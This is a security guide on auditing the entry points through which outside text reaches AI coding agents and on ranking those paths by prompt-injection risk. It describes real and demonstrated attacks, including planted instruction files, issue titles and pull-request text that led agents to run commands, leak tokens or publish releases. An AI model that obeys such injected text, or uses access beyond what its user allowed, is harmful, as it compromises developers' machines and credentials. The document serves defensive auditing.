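# Auditing untrusted inputs in AI developer tools and ranking them by reinjection risk

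## How outside text can steer an AI developer tool

AI developer tools use a large language model to work on software. The model reads code and documents, runs commands, edits files and, if the team allows it, opens pull requests or queries a database. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known. Much of what these tools read comes from people outside the team. Anyone with an account can comment on a public issue, and a CSV export contains whatever customers typed into a form. Sometimes such text leads the model to do something its user never asked for, which security researchers call prompt injection. A team audits its untrusted inputs to find where this could happen in its own set-up and decide which cases to deal with first.

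### One turn of a coding agent

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so the model can call tools and read their results. This software is called the harness. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, the user's request, files, tool results, and stored notes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex runs. Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix the bug in a certain public issue. The harness adds that request to the end of the text it has already assembled: base instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and when to ask for approval, standing instructions from several sources, and the current working directory.

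The model's answer is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is itself only text, the name of a tool with some arguments, and nothing happens until the harness executes it. Here the first call would probably fetch the issue. The harness appends the issue, comments included, to the context and queries the model again. The next call might open a source file, the one after that might run the tests, and so on until the model stops calling tools. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop as two equations:

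Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

In each round, the model uses its context to select from the available tools. The harness runs the selected tools against the environment (the disk, the network and any services the team has connected) and adds their output to the context for the next round. Outside text in that output can then influence which tools the model selects. For example, a comment that the agent fetches in round one helps determine the tool call in round two.

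In Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with the entire previous prompt, so the comment is normally still there many tool calls later. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may well retain some trace of the comment.

This is a security problem because the stranger who wrote the comment has no rights on the machine, while the agent that reads it may have many. A shell command runs on the developer's machine under the developer's account, unless a sandbox restricts it. On a build server, it runs with the server's credentials. Codex has a sandbox, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers (the Model Context Protocol is the common standard for connecting agents to other services) have to enforce their own limits. Security people call a privileged program a "confused deputy" if someone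 without privileges can get it to act for them. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

### Why nothing separates instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as that issue comment. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasises a third party who plants the instructions, which is right for attacks, but the same failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email client told to summarise messages and not to obey any requests in them. When a friendly message about a team event asked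 the recipient to reply with a confirmation, the model, Phi-3-medium, issued the call to send one.

Programmers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, where somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over. That fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer sets the structure of the command first and passes the form text in separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no such grammar. David C's explanation is that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

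Older advice, such as NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, told developers to sanitise what goes into a data store much as they would against SQL injection. Length limits and format checks give an attacker less room to write, but David C thinks the comparison to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that cleaning the input could fully prevent prompt injection. Wrapping the input in a strict format doesn't fully prevent it either. The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* points out that a JSON record can pass every check and still contain a free-text field, and one such field is enough for an attack.

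Vendors offer roles in place of a parser. The harness tags each stretch of the context as system, developer, user, assistant or tool text (the names vary a little), and vendors train their models to give higher roles precedence and to treat tool text as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models represent these roles internally as tagged. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the role off the model's internal activations. When they tagged real user messages as tool output, the probes still put the probability of user text at 76 to 88% on average in the four models tested. The models were going by how the text sounded rather than by its tag. The more strongly an injected command registered as user text, the more often the agent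 carried it out. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so it is unclear how far the result extends to the strongest current systems.

Zverev and colleagues had earlier tried to measure how well models separate instructions from data by looking only at their answers. Their test puts a small extra question, such as what a group of crows is called, once among the instructions and once in the data. The word "murder" should appear in the first answer but not in the second. Of the cases where the expected word appears in the first answer, the score is the share where it is absent from the second. No model they tried scored high, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024, so the scores are probably more outdated than the test itself.

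In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that the problem cannot go away. They consider the best possible guess at whether an internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the guess has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV measures the distance between the two distributions and reaches 1 only if they don't overlap, so any overlap means some error. The raw token representations trivially overlap, since instructions and data use the same words. For the later internal states, which decide a tool call, the preprint assumes overlap without deriving it. That is a large assumption, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues seem to me the better evidence.

 

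The proof also leaves out systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

Sources disagree somewhat about how well prompt injection can be prevented. David C thinks there may never be a full fix, and OpenAI, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee does, but also recommends building systems that limit the damage when manipulation works. An audit doesn't need to settle this dispute, because models resist many injections but still follow some, and an attacker can usually reword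 the text and try again. The audit therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow injected text, as OWASP, a non-profit for software security, also advises.

### The words an audit needs

Take a small team with a public code repository and an agent that helps with its issues.

An *entry point* is a place where text that someone outside the team can write or alter enters the workflow, such as the comment box under a public issue. Papers often call this a "source". The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's (2026) survey, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, can only post in repositories and publish documentation or web pages, which is enough for an indirect injection.

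A *privileged action* is a tool call with a security effect, such as running a command, writing code, using a credential or sending data out. Pushing a commit with the team's access token is an example. The papers' term for this is "sink".

According to OpenAI's post on designing agents, an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The audit therefore ranks *paths*. A path is one route from one entry point to one privileged action, including any storage in between. If an agent that reads comments can both push commits and send email, a single comment box creates two paths, which may need very different treatment.

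A *barrier* is anything on a path that can keep the outside text from reaching the model or stop the action after the model attempts it, such as the dialog where the developer must approve a push.

A *binding* is a standing connection that fills a prompt, cell, template or tool result with the current value of data held elsewhere. For example, a spreadsheet cell can use a fixed formula to show the latest customer remark, so its text changes whenever a customer writes. NVIDIA's example is an application that answers questions about people's favourite books. Readers fill in a form, their answers go into a database, and the application copies the matching entries into the prompt. A developer who reviews the prompt template can see the slot for these entries but not the text that will later fill it.

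*Reinjection* happens when outside text returns to a model's context. It can happen immediately, when a tool result brings back a comment, or later, through a file, database, summary or memory. For example, an agent might save notes on an issue thread and read them again afterward.

### Text that acts at once and text that waits

The Monday case is harder to audit. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare it to stored cross-site scripting, an older web attack in which a site saves a malicious comment that does harm when another visitor's browser loads it. They divide the process into four stages: injection, when outside text enters the system; persistence, when something derived from that text outlives the session; incorporation, when the derived material enters the context of a later session; and activation, when it changes what the agent does there.

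Xie and colleagues distinguish everything the system has saved from the portion that a given step loads into the context, and only the loaded portion can influence the model. Some of it loads by default, and some loads only if the agent searches for it, opens the file or calls the right tool. A system can also fail at one stage and not another. In their e-commerce trials, GLM-5.1 stored the injected text in 37% of cases but acted on it every time it was loaded again, while Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96% and then acted on it in about 40%. Testing only the last stage would give a misleading picture of both models.

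Default loading deserves particular suspicion in developer tools because of memory files, which hold notes that an agent reads at the start of a session. A project's memory file loads when the agent starts in that project, while one in the user's home directory typically loads at every launch. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of escalation that can result. A web page that enters as tool output has the lowest role and is gone when the session ends, but if the agent copies its contents into a memory file, they can return in a higher role and in unrelated projects. They report 282 context sources open to one or the other kind of escalation across twelve harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. They add that some vendors have since released versions that reduce the threat.

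*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how untrusted content can reappear later as trusted context, so that a later session inherits a decision about authority that no human made. Searching the stored files for the original wording won't reliably find this content, since the agent may have summarised it before storing it. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this by exposing the agent to a malicious instruction in an "exposure session", then giving it a legitimate task in a separate "trigger session" where the original content is absent. Examining only the trigger session would therefore not reveal the outside source.

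"Reinjection risk", which is not a settled term, means how likely text from an entry point is to return to a context and from there cause a privileged action, weighted by the harm. The established terms each cover part of this. "Indirect" describes how the text was delivered, and "stored" means that it waits somewhere before it acts. Xie and colleagues treat these as independent, so an injection can be both. In a "recursive" injection, described in Schulhoff's *Recursive Injection*, one model's output carries an instruction into a second model, as can happen when a coding agent's summary goes to a reviewing agent. Unlike these three terms, which describe kinds of attack, reinjection risk describes a path, which can be high or low risk before anyone has attacked it.

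The audit has four steps. The team lists the tool's entry points, including those that lead in through storage. It traces which of them can reach a privileged action, and by what route. It ranks those routes by reinjection risk, taking into account the barriers on each. Then it tests the ranking with harmless trial text, because an untested ranking rests on guesses about what the model will follow and what the barriers will stop.

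## What the published checklists cover and omit

Most published guidance on AI security ranks kinds of risk, such as prompt injection or supply-chain compromise, for the industry as a whole. An audit has to rank one team's own input paths, which an industry-wide order can't do. For example, OWASP's list puts prompt injection first whether a team's agent reads public issues while holding a deployment key or reads only its own files in a sandbox.

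OWASP's list for agentic applications, read together with its list for language-model applications, is a sensible starting point for a coding agent. The two lists give a team a vocabulary and a set of attacks to look for. A short practitioner checklist helps more with finding entry points, and OWASP's testing guide helps more with planning trials. The team will mostly have to work out for itself how to rank the paths.

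### The documents side by side

*OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project on 3 August 2026, explains ten risks and gives attack scenarios and mitigations for them. The top five, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs), supply-chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The next five are unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

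OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with categories such as agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who place the boundary between the two lists where a model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects downstream. By that test, a coding agent belongs with the agentic list. But many real incidents fall on that boundary, according to Respan, which sells security testing for agents. OWASP advises people to read both lists.

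Neither list is a test method, but OWASP has two separate guides to testing. Respan describes the AI Testing Guide as a set of test methods, threat modelling and checklists. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide divides adversarial testing into phases, from the model alone to the running system. MITRE ATLAS, another common reference, catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems.

Several security companies have also published short checklists based on the 2026 list. Citadelo's checklist begins with untrusted content, while Respan's advice covers how to set the scope of a test. The table compares the documents on the same four questions.

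| Document | How to list entry points | How to trace them to actions | How to rank them | How to test the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Names kinds of surface, such as tool output and memory | Example attacks, and a model that links risk categories | Ranks ten risk categories | Left to OWASP's testing guides |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Names kinds of agent risk | By category, such as tool misuse | Numbers ten risk categories | Supplies risks to test for |
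| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Through threat modelling | Through threat modelling | Leaves the choice of what to test to the team | Test methods and checklists |
| MITRE ATLAS | Names attack techniques | Groups techniques by the attacker's aim | No ranking | Supplies techniques to imitate |
| Citadelo's checklist | Map every place where untrusted content reaches the model | Review each tool and its permissions | By worst outcome | Assumes that injection succeeds |
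| Respan's scoping advice | Name the feature that exposes the system to each OWASP category | Stops at the feature | No ranking of paths | Sort tests by the access they need, and report untested categories as untested |

### What an audit can take from the OWASP list

OWASP's entry on prompt injection contains an example very close to the issue-comment case. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes it. An attacker plants text in a "low-privilege but trusted channel", such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The user's model reads the text and acts on it with its own elevated credentials. It may copy out repositories, dump databases or change the configuration of the developer's editor, none of which the attacker could do directly.

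OWASP's example traces a complete path from entry point to privileged action, and OWASP attributes the danger to the gap between the attacker's rights and the model's. A team can use the example as a pattern and ask which of its own channels look trusted but accept text from anybody. However, OWASP gives no procedure for finding those channels. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the 2026 document as placing the exposed surface wherever a model reads untrusted input, "which is to say everywhere". That may be true, but it is too broad to audit. A team needs a list of places with a note of who can write to each.

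The list is more useful as a reminder of inputs and outputs a team would otherwise forget. In Respan's summary, injected text can arrive through retrieved documents, tool output, images, audio, the model's own intermediate reasoning and persistent memory. The entry on improper output handling now covers terminals and code editors that act on ANSI escape sequences, which are control codes hidden in ordinary text output, and programs that automatically fetch any outside resource the model's answer refers to. An automatic fetch can carry private data out without any tool call, so a team that lists only the agent's tools would miss it. The entry on sensitive information disclosure adds tool-call arguments, logs, telemetry and reasoning traces as ways data can leak.

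The entry on excessive agency helps a team trace its paths. In one case Respan describes, an integration meant only to read from a database connects under an identity that can also update and delete. Anyone who judged this tool by its name or description would think it harmless, so the audit has to record what each tool's credential permits.

OWASP's list has no separate entry for untrusted text that is stored and read later. It treats an injection that survives in memory as part of prompt injection. Its entry on data and model poisoning applies anywhere that data is "ingested, transformed, retrieved, or reused", as Respan puts it, and its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers the similarity search behind many agent memories. Attacks on that search can succeed even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. Readers have to combine all three entries to find what OWASP covers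 on reinjection.

OWASP does connect its categories to one another. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a target with three rings:

- The outer ring contains the ways in, which are prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning.
- The middle ring contains what passes an attack on and makes it worse: hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, improper output handling and, above all, excessive agency.
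- At the centre are the harms, namely leaked data, runaway consumption of resources, and misinformation.

OWASP's diagram is close to a path, but it links types of risk. To use it, a team would have to replace each type with part of its own system, for instance "prompt injection" with the comment box on its public repository and "excessive agency" with the token that lets the agent push to the main branch. Two comment boxes with very different consequences would look the same on the diagram.

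The identifier LLM06 meant excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so Respan advises recording the edition with every finding. OWASP has moved its references to other frameworks into a single appendix. According to Invicti, the appendix maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, two NIST documents and OWASP's own scheme for scoring AI vulnerabilities. This helps teams that have to report findings in another framework's categories.

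### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

In earlier editions, the project ranked risks solely by hundreds of practitioners' votes on which mattered most. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, a founder and co-chair of the project, told ReversingLabs that it then built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%.

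The vote still carried three-quarters of the weight, and incidents carried one quarter. The project leads said that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. They also said that a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where votes and incidents differed sharply.

Voters' rankings and the incident record agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, and largely agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second. They differed most on misinformation, which moved from ninth to seventh; voters ranked it near the bottom although it was near the top in the incident record. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to OWASP, raw incidents alone would have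 left it out of the top ten.

The two percentages are not enough to reproduce the order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If disclosure ranked about second on both measures, its average rank would be about 2, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as scores or the tiers that the project leads mention.

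An incident count measures how often problems occurred and were recorded, but not how severe the harm was. It also doesn't account for what a given agent can reach, so a team auditing its own tools can't use the count to estimate how likely a problem is on each path.

### Is prompt injection rare or just rarely recorded?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Another possible explanation is that practitioners overrate the risk. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known flaw specific to language models, and people may vote for what they have heard most about. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused real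 harm.

The count alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. An injection enters a public database only if someone attempts it, it works, someone notices and reports it, and whoever sorts the report recognises it as an injection. Strong defences would lower the number, but so would a lack of attackers or poor detection. To support its explanation, OWASP would need figures for blocked attempts or a comparison showing that teams with weak defences suffer more successful injections, and a count of public incidents includes neither.

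The explanation also doesn't fit well with Wilson's other comment to ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is true, the models' own resistance probably isn't keeping the count down, but the restrictions around them could be. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-management company, gives the example of a fooled agent that can reach one record instead of a whole database, which turns "a breach into a log entry". People don't file public reports about incidents that small. This version of the defence effect is plausible, but it doesn't help a team that hasn't put such limits in place.

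Experiments such as the e-commerce trials by Xie and colleagues conflict with the claim that the risk is overrated because injections seldom work. A more modest claim is that injections work but few attackers have bothered with them so far. The public record can't rule that out, and it may be partly true. I wouldn't lower a path's rating on that basis, because attackers can become interested in a technique much faster than a team can rearrange its permissions.

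The low count may also reflect how people label incidents. OWASP's own diagram shows prompt injection as an entry point and disclosure as a harm, so a single event can be both. If an issue comment leads an agent to publish a private repository, the incident could reasonably be classified as prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure. A report that describes only the leaked repository will probably be counted as disclosure. Some of the incidents that moved excessive agency up the list may have begun with injected text.

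A public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, avoids part of this problem by letting one record carry several OWASP labels. It holds 7,725 incidents, close to the number OWASP began with, but the two collections may not be the same. It also marks each record as curated, reviewed or automatic, which shows that not every label has had the same scrutiny.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, gave a much higher figure in 2025, claiming that "simple prompts" caused 35% of real-world AI security incidents. That phrase may well include users who type something malicious into a chatbot, which is a different problem from text planted in an issue. The vendor also has an interest in reporting a large number. Even so, the two collections almost certainly differ in what they include or how they label it, since the same category makes up a third of incidents in one and misses the top ten in the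 other.

Official definitions may widen the gap. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 classify an action caused by injected text as an instructed action, which excludes it from their category of control incidents. If an agent pushes a commit because of an instruction in a comment, a tally of control incidents will omit it, however serious the result. A team that keeps its own incident log can avoid this omission by recording the entry point, action and harm in separate fields.

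The low count is weak evidence about the risk in either direction. Labelling and containment could together explain much of it, but OWASP hasn't shown this or the defence effect. An audit should estimate likelihoods from trials on the team's own set-up.

Misinformation also has a high count, although it involves no attacker. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent can file that ticket through the same tools an injected instruction would use. Limiting those tools helps in both cases, but a filter for malicious text would not catch the assistant's mistake.

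### Two practitioner checklists

Citadelo's checklist comes closest to covering the first step of an audit. It tells a team to assume that prompt injection will succeed, map every place where untrusted content can reach the model, and identify the worst outcome if that content contained malicious instructions. Its examples are user input, uploaded files, web pages, retrieved documents and emails. A developer team would have to add issues, code comments, package documentation and the output of its connected tools.

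Asking about the worst outcome gives a rough ranking, and it is probably the best single question for a small team with an hour to spare. But if an agent can push code, every place it reads from has much the same worst outcome, so a public comment box ranks level with a document that only two colleagues can edit. To separate them, the team has to ask how easily an outsider can write to each one, how often the agent reads it, and what could block the push.

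Another checklist item is to run tools with the requesting user's rights, so the agent can never do more than that person could. This prevents an ordinary employee from reaching an administrator's data through a shared agent. It does little in the issue comment example, where the requester is a developer with plenty of access. OWASP's example of the trusted channel depends on the model's elevated credentials, and capping them at a developer's level would still leave them high. In that case, the agent needs fewer rights than the developer has, at least while it is reading text from outside.

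Respan instead advises going through the ten OWASP categories and naming the feature that makes each one reachable, such as the memory store for prompt injection or the tool definitions for excessive agency. If no feature matches a category, either the category doesn't apply or the team has overlooked something. This is a good way to check an inventory for gaps, but it works poorly for building one because a single feature can hide dozens of entry points. For example, a tool that fetches web pages exposes the agent to content from anyone who can publish a page.

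Respan also recommends sorting tests by the access they need. Anyone who can talk to the agent can try some attacks, but testing for poisoned data requires seeing how the data gets in. Without that sorting, a team can easily mistake an inconclusive result for a pass. Respan sells such tests and gives this advice alongside a description of its product, but the advice is sound, because talking to the agent won't test a path that runs through a nightly import.

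Practitioners disagree about what to prioritise. Hayes told ReversingLabs that he would spend less of his budget on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the agent can reach. That suggests starting an audit from the privileged actions, which are usually fewer than the entry points and easier to list. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize argues that adding more gates and approval steps, the usual form of such limits, will not make an agent secure, because its behaviour is new on every run and nobody can approve it in advance. He would prefer systems that detect a failure quickly and adapt.

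His point is an argument against one-off reviews and a good reason to repeat the tests after every change of model or tool. It is a much weaker argument against narrow credentials because, as Hayes notes, permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. A token without push access can't be used to push code, whatever the model generates.

### Verification standards and government guidance

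OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can verify one at a time, and OWASP's cheat sheets give developers short advice on particular defences. Both are most useful once a team knows which paths it has. For example, a reviewer can confirm that an approval dialog exists without learning that a second tool bypasses it to reach the same repository. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against relying on cleaned inputs and is worth reading first, though it argues about design and doesn't set out an audit.

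Other official documents address whole organisations. Cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in spring 2026. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and its October 2026 tenets deal with agent identity, which bears on whose credentials an agent uses. Companion guides from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) extend its existing security controls to AI systems. A team whose employer already reports against one of these frameworks will want to map its findings to that framework after the audit.

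The Agent Control Standard is newer. Its backers donated it to OWASP, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced it on 2 September as a way to extend the project's guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement", meaning rules that software applies while the agent works. These rules can serve as barriers on a path, but somebody still has to decide which actions they should stop and for which inputs. The standard also has an inventory format. Before adopting the format for an audit, a team should check whether it can record who can write the text that arrives through each connection.

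## Listing entry points in repositories, web pages and connected tools

An agent fixing one faulty API call might read the repository, public documentation and a GitHub issue, according to a sponsored article in SC Media. The team's first job is to list all such sources, along with the text the harness loads at the start, and note who can change each one.

### Building the list

An agent's entry points need a separate list for each environment where it runs, because the agent reads different inputs with different permissions on a laptop than on a build server. The team starts each list by looking up the agent's tools, configuration and credentials.

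For every tool, the team asks what text it can return and where that text comes from. The shell needs more than one row because it can return a source file, a test log or a downloaded page, and the team can find out what the agent uses it for only by checking the logs.

The configuration includes instruction files, connected MCP servers, plugins, skills, and any settings that make the harness run commands automatically. Some of it is in the project folder, and some may be in the developer's home directory or in company-wide settings.

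The credentials are all the tokens, keys and login sessions that the agent's process can use. Each one gives access to a service that may return outside text. Company records may not show which credentials an agent can use. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents people build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and bypass the usual identity controls. The team will have to ask the people who set up those agents.

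Each item then needs answers to three questions:

- Who can write it? The answer should name the least privileged person who could get text in. "The team" is wrong for a project file if the team merges changes from outside contributors.
- Does the agent load it unasked? If so, a developer can't avoid it by wording requests carefully.
- Which account does the agent run under when it reads the item? This decides what the text could lead to.

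For the small team with a public repository, part of the list might look like this:

| Item | Who can write it | Loaded unasked? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue titles, read by a sorting job on the build server | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes, whenever someone opens an issue | The build server's token |
| Issue comments, read on a laptop | Anyone with a GitHub account | No, only when a task calls for them | The developer's own |
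| The project's instruction file | Committers, contributors whose changes they merge, and any program that runs in the folder | Yes, at the start of a session | The developer's own |
| Descriptions of connected tools | Whoever runs each tool's server | Yes | The developer's own |
| Events in the error tracker | Any visitor to the team's website | No, only when the agent queries the tracker | The developer's own, plus a tracker token |

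The list also needs rows for CSV imports, shared documents, database fields and the agent's memory. These are harder to audit because text stored there can return to the agent's context weeks later.

The team then reads the logged contexts of real sessions, at least one for each kind of job the agent does. The log has to contain what the harness sent to the model, because a chat transcript usually leaves out tool descriptions and instruction files. These are easy to forget because nobody sees them being added. Someone then labels each passage in the log with the row it came from.

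If a session contains text that matches no row, the list is missing an entry point. For example, a session about a failing test might include a package author's message urging users to upgrade, which arrived in the output of an install command. If the list has no row for install output, it needs one. A service's access log can also show missing entries, such as an unlisted wiki that the agent regularly uses its token to read. If a row never matches anything in the logs, the agent may no longer use that source, or the sample may have missed a monthly job that does.

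The quickest check is to look at the context just before the first tool call, because everything in it except the developer's request was loaded automatically. Logs can't replace a review of the tools and configuration, because they cover only the sampled sessions, and an attacker can choose a source that the agent rarely reads.

### Source files and instruction files

A developer who asks an agent to get a stranger's project running gives the agent a repository whose publisher controls every file. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated the risk for 0DIN, Mozilla's network for finding flaws in AI systems. Their entry points were a project's setup notes and an error message. Claude Code followed the notes, hit the error and ran the setup command that the message recommended. That command fetched further commands from a record the researchers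 controlled. These opened a shell on the machine under the developer's account, with access to any keys and tokens stored there. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the case as a proof of concept, and no real victim was involved.

Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the repository contained no malicious code, and a scanner looking for known malware would find nothing. But the setup script plainly ran whatever it downloaded, which a careful reviewer might have questioned. Because of this case, the list needs separate rows for error messages and for anything a setup script fetches while it runs, since "README" covers neither.

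Instruction files such as Codex's AGENTS.md and Claude Code's CLAUDE.md deserve more attention than ordinary files because the agent loads them automatically and is supposed to follow them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a real attempt to exploit this. The security company Forever found an AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines and aimed at Codex. It was written to make the agent install a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the attempt, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

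Forever then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Codex also changed computer-wide settings, so every later session in any project would have run the attacker's command.

The researchers tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file they wrote themselves. About half the time, the agent followed the file and sent the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled, which let them take over the account. The 90% and 50% rates come from different files with different instructions, so they don't show how much safer one product is than the other.

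Maloyan and Namiot report an earlier series of tests, called AIShellJack, that put 314 different injections into the instruction files of repositories. Success rates ranged from 41% for attempts to gain a lasting foothold to 84% for attempts to steal data. Together with Forever's results, this is good evidence that malicious instruction files often work. Neither set of tests measured how often such files appear in the repositories a given team opens.

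Settings files belong next to instruction files on the list, although a model may never read them. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a real attack from June 2026 in which a self-spreading program planted project settings in public repositories. When a developer opened one of these repositories in VS Code or started Claude Code in it, the software immediately ran the attacker's program. The worm also altered a project's test script, so build servers that ran the tests would run the program too. Even a model that resists every injection would not prevent this, because the program starts without any decision by the model.

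### Issues and pull requests

Besides commenting on issues, strangers can propose code changes to a public repository in a pull request. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes a demonstration on Microsoft's service for hosting and building code, where the entry point was hidden text in a pull request. The agent had the reviewing developer's permissions, which extended beyond the project under review, and it fetched data from another project and posted it back. The reviewer couldn't see the injected text on the page, so a team should list entry points from the raw text the agent receives.

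The risk grows when an agent runs on the build server and starts automatically whenever a stranger posts something. Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent, suffered an attack on such a set-up. On 21 December 2025, it added a job that used Claude to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

According to Cline, the job's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. But the job shared a cache of files, kept to speed up later runs, with the job that published nightly releases. Khan, who found the flaw, showed in *Clinejection* that an attacker could use text in an issue title to reach the publishing credentials through this cache. According to Snyk, the credentials for nightly builds were enough to publish an official release because the editor marketplaces tie such tokens to a publisher, npm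 ties them to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used a still-valid npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. This version installed OpenClaw, a different agent, without users' permission. It stayed up for about eight hours, and Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that nobody accessed user data.

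*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a forensic reconstruction, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test before he had published it and used the same flaw to steal the credentials. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Either way, an audit that recorded only "reads the repository, writes to issues" would have ranked this job near the bottom. The account column should also list what the job shares with other jobs, such as caches and machines.

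An attacker can get data out through an agent whose token only allows it to post comments on a public repository. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated an attack he calls "Comment and Control" on build-server agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that text in titles, issues and comments made the agents reveal API keys and access tokens, which could come back to the attacker in an ordinary comment. *GitLost* describes another demonstration, in which Levi posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows leaked data from the organisation's private repositories.

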